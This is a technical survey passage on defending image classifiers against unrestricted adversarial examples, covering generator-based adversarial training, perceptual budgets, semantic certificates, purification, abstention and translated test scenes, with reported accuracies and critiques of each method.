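Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, kept the two-layer problem of adversarial training but put a translation network $G$ inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, G(x,a), y)\Big].$$

$G(x,a)$ is a translated version of the photograph $x$. The short list of numbers $a$ controls the translation, for example how much snow covers a street sign. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which $G(x,a) = x + a$ and $a$ is restricted to a norm ball $A$.

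Robey and colleagues trained $G$ first, on two unmatched sets of pictures such as signs in clear weather and signs in snow. They used MUNIT, a network that encodes the content of a picture separately from its conditions and can produce many outputs for one input. Only the conditions varied afterwards, through two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones, each between −1 and 1. With $G$ fixed, they trained the classifier. One version of the training handles each batch of photographs as follows:

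1. Draw random settings for each photograph, translate the batch and add up the classifier's loss.
2. Repeat this a set number of times, and keep the settings that gave the highest total.
3. Adjust the classifier's weights to lower the loss on those translated images and on the originals.

A second version replaces the random draws with gradient ascent on the settings, much like PGD. A third version trains on all the random translations without searching for the worst one.

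The main tests used CURE-TSR, a collection of street-sign pictures with bad conditions at five levels of severity. $G$ learned from clear pictures and pictures at level 2, and the classifier learned from labelled clear pictures only. The competing methods also used labels for level 2. The table shows accuracy at level 5, which no method used in training.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with PGD | Random search through $G$ |
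|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Training against pixel noise made the classifier worse than ordinary training did for two of the four conditions.

A translation network can also be useful on a dataset it was not trained on. Robey and colleagues trained one to change the brightness of German traffic signs, then used it to train a classifier for CURE-TSR. Accuracy under changed brightness rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. They also applied a brightness network and a contrast network in sequence to train a house-number classifier to handle both changes at once. In the harder of two such tests, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%.

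The results on ImageNet photographs with artificial weather are harder to interpret. Training with $G$ raised accuracy on brightened pictures from 26.9% to 53.0%, but the augmentation method AugMix did better in fog, with 29.1% against 24.6%. AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the other four conditions. Random guessing among the 50 classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong with the AugMix baseline.

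The defence protects only against changes the generator can produce. Robey and colleagues saved one generator at eight points during its training and used each copy to train a classifier. After 10 rounds, the generator produced noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as an undefended one. Accuracy rose as the generator improved, up to 4,000 rounds. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned generator will reflect real conditions.

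They also tested their classifiers on difficult pictures but did not attack the finished models. This may explain why random search often beat gradient ascent, the reverse of the usual result for pixel perturbations. On brightened house numbers, for example, random search gave 70.9% accuracy and gradient ascent 52.2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes the method in its part on distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. An attacker who trains a different generator, as Kakizaki and Yoshida did, can make changes that the defender's network never produces.

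### Learning the set from matched pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, kept a norm and a budget but applied them to a latent code $z$:

$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

The network $g$ takes a photograph and a code and produces an altered photograph. BoundStyle, the 2026 attack on face recognition, searches a set of the same form, so both attackers and defenders can use the idea.

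To train $g$, Wong and Kolter needed pairs of pictures, one of them an altered version of the other. An encoder compresses the alteration into a code, and $g$ applies the code to the original. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages codes that stray from a learned normal distribution. Wong and Kolter proved that if this loss is low enough, some code within the budget reproduces the altered picture closely. For any real pair $(x,\tilde x)$, one can also measure how closely:

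$$\min_{\|z\|\le\epsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\,\tilde x\big).$$

On CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, artificial weather and digital damage, the average distance was 0.005. If this distance is the mean squared error per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, the typical error is about 0.07, or 18 levels out of 255. The set would then come close to the real alterations, but the typical error would still be larger than a standard pixel budget.

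Wong and Kolter ran PGD on the latent code to train and test classifiers. About half of the alterations have codes within a radius of 3.9, and about three quarters within 10.2.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the altered images | 90.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
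| On random outputs of $g$ | 94.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst outputs of $g$ | 94.6% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement over the altered images came from using $g$ at all. Searching for its worst outputs added only three points at the smaller radius but twelve at the larger one.

The classifiers in the last two rows have an advantage because the same network $g$ supplied both their training images and the attack. A fairer test used no attacker and three kinds of damage that were absent from $g$'s training data. In that test, the classifier trained on the worst outputs was 89.9% accurate, compared with 85.0% for the one trained on altered images and 68.1% for the one trained in the ordinary way.

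Matched pairs are easy to get for blur, which a program can add to any picture, but much harder to get for a person before and after dyeing their hair, with the same pose and lighting. Robey and colleagues avoided the need for matched pairs by using unmatched sets, which give less control over what the network learns to change.

### Separating what matters from what doesn't

In StyleGAN, the coarse part of the latent code mostly controls features such as pose, and the fine part mostly controls colours. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used this division for training. They write $z_\parallel$ for the part of the code that may affect the label and $z_\perp$ for the part that doesn't, and solve

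$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(\theta,\, \mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ turns a code into a picture. For each training photograph, they first find a code that reproduces it. They keep the coarse part, take the fine part from a random face, and adjust the fine part by gradient ascent to mislead the classifier.

On CelebA, this raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. Using random fine parts without the search gave 90.36%, and adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave 89.29%. These figures are for ordinary test photographs, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker.

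The search helps most when the generator rarely produces the difficult cases. Gowal and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue and trained StyleGAN on a set in which 99.9% were red. A simple classifier trained on random outputs was 53.6% accurate on digits of all three colours, compared with 85.0% for one trained with the search. With a balanced generator, training on random outputs gave slightly higher accuracy than training with the search, at 88.6% compared with 85.1%.

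The method assumes that the fine part of the code does not affect the label. That is reasonable when the label is smiling but wrong when it is hair colour, which a change of fine style can alter. Gowal and colleagues concede that a suitable division of the code is rarely available, because people don't always know which variations should affect the label. Protecting a face recogniser this way would require knowing which numbers in StyleGAN's code can change without altering a person's identity.

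### A perceptual budget

A defender can do without a generator by limiting the perceptual distance $d$ instead of the norm:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\tau} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* takes this approach, with LPIPS as the distance. The search may change any pixel by any amount as long as the LPIPS distance stays below $\tau$, so the defence doesn't depend on what a particular network can generate. The paper reports that the resulting robustness extends to types of attack not used in training. In 2020, Robey and colleagues described an attack based on a learned perceptual distance as the strongest imperceptible attack they knew of.

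*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* aims to cover every change that fools a model but that people can't see, which excludes visible changes such as turning brown hair blond. Raising the LPIPS bound $\tau$ enough to allow a new hair colour would probably also allow changes to the face itself, since LPIPS measures appearance and not identity. Some images within the bound would then no longer have the original label, as happens with a large pixel budget. Perceptual training therefore suits slight warps and tints better than translations. It also relies on LPIPS, which Ghildyal and Liu showed an attacker can fool.

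### Training on finished adversarial images

The most direct defence is to make unrestricted examples and add them to the training data with their correct labels. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) did this with StyleGAN. StyleGAN has style variables, which control features from the camera's viewpoint down to colours, and noise variables, which control fine random detail. The attack adjusts either kind in small steps, following the sign of the classifier's gradient, until the classifier's prediction changes.

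They kept only images that had fooled the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches tended to produce less realistic images. For segmentation, they used a generator that creates scenes from label maps and kept the first ten images it produced for each scene.

| Task | Ordinary images, before and after | Adversarial images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN), ten classes | 88.9%, 89.5% | 0.0%, 78.4% |
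| Gender of faces (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7%, 96.2% | 0.0%, 83.6% |
| Segmentation | 67.9%, 69.3% | 2.7%, 60.2% |

Norm-bounded adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but here accuracy rose slightly. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute this to the realism of the images. As evidence, they trained other classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' attack, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. The extra data could also account for some of the rise. Training on the same number of unattacked StyleGAN images would have tested this, but they report no such comparison.

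The figures for adversarial images need more caution. The original classifiers score zero by design, because the attack continued until they were wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers attacked the retrained classifiers afresh. If they reused the old images, 78.4% is the share of those images that no longer work, and a new attack might find others that do.

The labels are another possible weakness. For scenes and objects, three workers judged each adversarial image, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. Poursaeed and colleagues report no such check for faces, even though their attack sometimes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. Training on those faces with their original labels may teach a classifier to ignore features that people use to judge gender.

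The same paper reports how a smoothed classifier labels unrestricted examples, which Kakizaki and Yoshida did not test. With randomised smoothing, a ResNet-50 was 63.1% accurate on ordinary images, 37.8% on images with altered noise variables and 21.7% on images with altered style. The certificates remain true, but smoothing didn't prevent these errors.

### What a semantic certificate proves

A certificate can also cover the settings of a transformation. For example, it might guarantee that the label stays the same for every rotation angle up to ten degrees. Such guarantees are easier to prove for some transformations than others. Two small shifts combine into one larger shift, which lets a proof relate nearby settings to each other, but zoom blur and pixelation have no such simple rule.

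*GSmooth* (2022) deals with these cases by training a surrogate network to imitate the transformation, then proving a bound for the surrogate. Let $T$ be the real transformation, $\hat T$ the surrogate and $h$ the smoothed classifier. The proof concerns statements of the form

$$h(\hat T(x,a)) = h(x) \quad\text{for every } a \text{ with } \|a\| < R.$$

Applying this to real blur also requires assuming that $\hat T(x,a)$ is close enough to $T(x,a)$. The proof doesn't establish that, and a surrogate that fits its training images well may still be inaccurate on a new photograph.

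Wong and Kolter report numerical results for a certificate that uses a generator $g$. They applied randomised smoothing to the latent code $z$ by adding noise to it, running $g$ to produce an image, classifying the image, and taking a vote over 10,000 repetitions. The certificate covers every image that $g$ can produce from a code inside the certified radius.

With the strongest noise they tried, they could certify the correct label for 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9 and for none at 10.2. They had chosen the noise so that the procedure could certify a radius of at most 10.2, and only if all 10,000 votes agreed. Their best adversarially trained classifier withstood actual attacks at a radius of 3.9 on 66.1% of test images.

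The radius determines which kinds of change the guarantee covers. Codes within a radius of 3.9 cover most cases of defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, snow and frost, the changes most like those a translation network makes to a street scene.

Such a guarantee also depends on two unproven assumptions about the generator. The first is that $g$ can produce the change in question. A real foggy photograph may be close to one of $g$'s outputs without being equal to it, and the certificate doesn't cover such photographs. Covering them would take a second certificate, in pixels, around every output. The second assumption is that $g$ preserves the true label. If some code within the radius turns a cat into something people would call a dog, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer for that picture.

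### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Image-to-image translation can also serve as a defence. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a network based on pix2pix to turn attacked images back into the originals. Paired training data is easy to make here because the defender can attack ordinary photographs. The loss combines a discriminator term, the L1 distance to the original and a comparison of VGG-19 features. For ImageNet, the training set held 18,000 pictures, 3,000 for each of six pixel attacks.

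Cleaning the images doesn't change the classifier. It raised an Inception-v3 classifier's accuracy from 2.4% to 69.8% under PGD and from 0.5% to 70.4% under AutoAttack. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.1%.

A cleaner trained on only one attack gave uneven results. The one trained on PGD restored accuracy to 73.8% against DeepFool, which no cleaner was trained on, but only to 27.8% against AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 89.6% of the original pictures and on 94.6% of those attacked with the fast gradient sign method and then cleaned. This is odd, because a network that only restored the originals couldn't raise accuracy above 89.6%. The attack uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the cleaner may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

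Zhang and colleagues tested only pixel perturbations, and their approach would have difficulty with translated images. A network can learn to recognise and remove noise because the pattern doesn't belong in a photograph. But blond hair is normal in a photograph, and when a translation has turned brown hair blond, nothing in the picture shows the original colour. A network that turned all blond hair brown would damage photographs of blond people.

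Diffusion purification has the same problem. It adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial pattern too. Suppose the noisy image keeps 95% of each original value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A pixel perturbation of 0.03 is about a tenth as strong as the noise at each pixel, and the model is unlikely to restore it because photographs rarely contain such patterns. But hair recoloured blond that fills a fifth of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph covers about 10,000 pixels. Averaged over that area, the noise is only about 0.003, while a colour change of 0.4 is still 0.38. The blond colour is therefore still easy to detect in the noisy image, and the model reproduces it.

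Huang and Tang's tests of their unrestricted attack, ScoreAdv, fit this explanation, since cleaning with a diffusion model weakened PGD much more than it weakened ScoreAdv.

Cleaning might still work better against translated faces than this suggests. Successful impersonation probably depends on something in the image besides the visible edit. If that something is a faint pattern, a cleaner could remove it without changing the hair, and the recogniser would then classify the face as it would any other blond translation. The faces Kakizaki and Yoshida generated would be a good test of this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

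All such results depend on whether the attacker accounts for the cleaner. If $C$ is the cleaner and $f$ the classifier, an ordinary attack raises the loss of $f(x')$, while an adaptive attack raises the loss of $f(C(x'))$. When $C$ is a neural network, gradients can pass through it, so the attacker can look for images that remain adversarial after cleaning. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the budget, but they made the attacks against the classifier alone. They also found that saving and reloading the attacked images was enough to improve accuracy, which suggests that those attacks were fragile even without the cleaner.

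Defense-GAN, an earlier defence, rebuilds each image with a GAN before classification, so that only realistic content should remain. Robey and colleagues recount that a later attack broke it by searching the images that the GAN can produce. An unrestricted attack that works through a generator already searches images of this kind, so such a defence may not stop it.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add a fixed amount of noise to the image, run it through a diffusion network and train a small classifier on the network's internal features, without producing a cleaned picture. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, but they acknowledge that it doesn't match the best adversarially trained models, and they tested it only against norm-bounded attacks.

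Their scores also vary strangely between attacks. One CIFAR-10 version kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 44% under APGD, an improved form of PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. The random noise may have disrupted the attack's gradients, or the AutoAttack figures, which are all whole percentages, may come from a small sample. Another version kept 61% under PGD but only 4% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

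### Declining to answer

A classifier that can abstain doesn't have to label every translated image correctly, as long as it can detect when it might be wrong. The 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest allowed classifiers to abstain, provided they still labelled most ordinary pictures.

The simplest rule is to abstain when the highest probability is below a threshold. A threshold of 90% would reject a face that only narrowly fools the model, and Kakizaki and Yoshida's training required no more than that. But an attacker who knows the threshold can train for a larger logit lead over the runner-up, and a lead of 2.2 is enough to reach 90% if only two names are plausible. Song and colleagues' search could pass the threshold without this change, because it already keeps raising the target model's confidence in the wrong label.

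Someone also has to handle the cases on which the classifier abstains. At an online identity check, staff can look at the photograph, and their judgement is close to that of the oracle that defines the true label. A filter for millions of uploaded pictures has to block the uncertain ones or let them through, and letting them through is what a harasser wants.

### Translated scenes as tests

Developers can use translation networks to find failures before an attacker does. DeepRoad, a 2018 system for testing self-driving software, translated driving scenes into snow and rain and compared the steering angles that a network predicted before and after. If $s$ is the predicted angle, the test looks for scenes where

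$$|s(G(x)) - s(x)| > \tau.$$

Nobody has to know the correct steering angle, because snow seldom changes the direction of the road. A good driver might slow down but would steer in roughly the same way.

This kind of test can reveal failures but can't rule them out, and the generator may cause some of the failures. If it paints over a lane marking, a different steering angle may be reasonable. Generated scenes can also be hard to process for reasons unrelated to the weather, as Shen and colleagues' repainted streets seemed to be. A useful control is to translate a clear scene into another clear scene. If the steering angle changes there too, snow isn't the cause.

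A model that does better than another on generated images can do worse under real conditions. Wong and Kolter trained networks to label the materials in photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting. Under the worst lighting their generator could produce, the adversarially trained network was 35.4% accurate and a network trained on the real photographs 27.1%. Under real changes in lighting, the network trained on photographs did better, with 45.2% against 41.7%.
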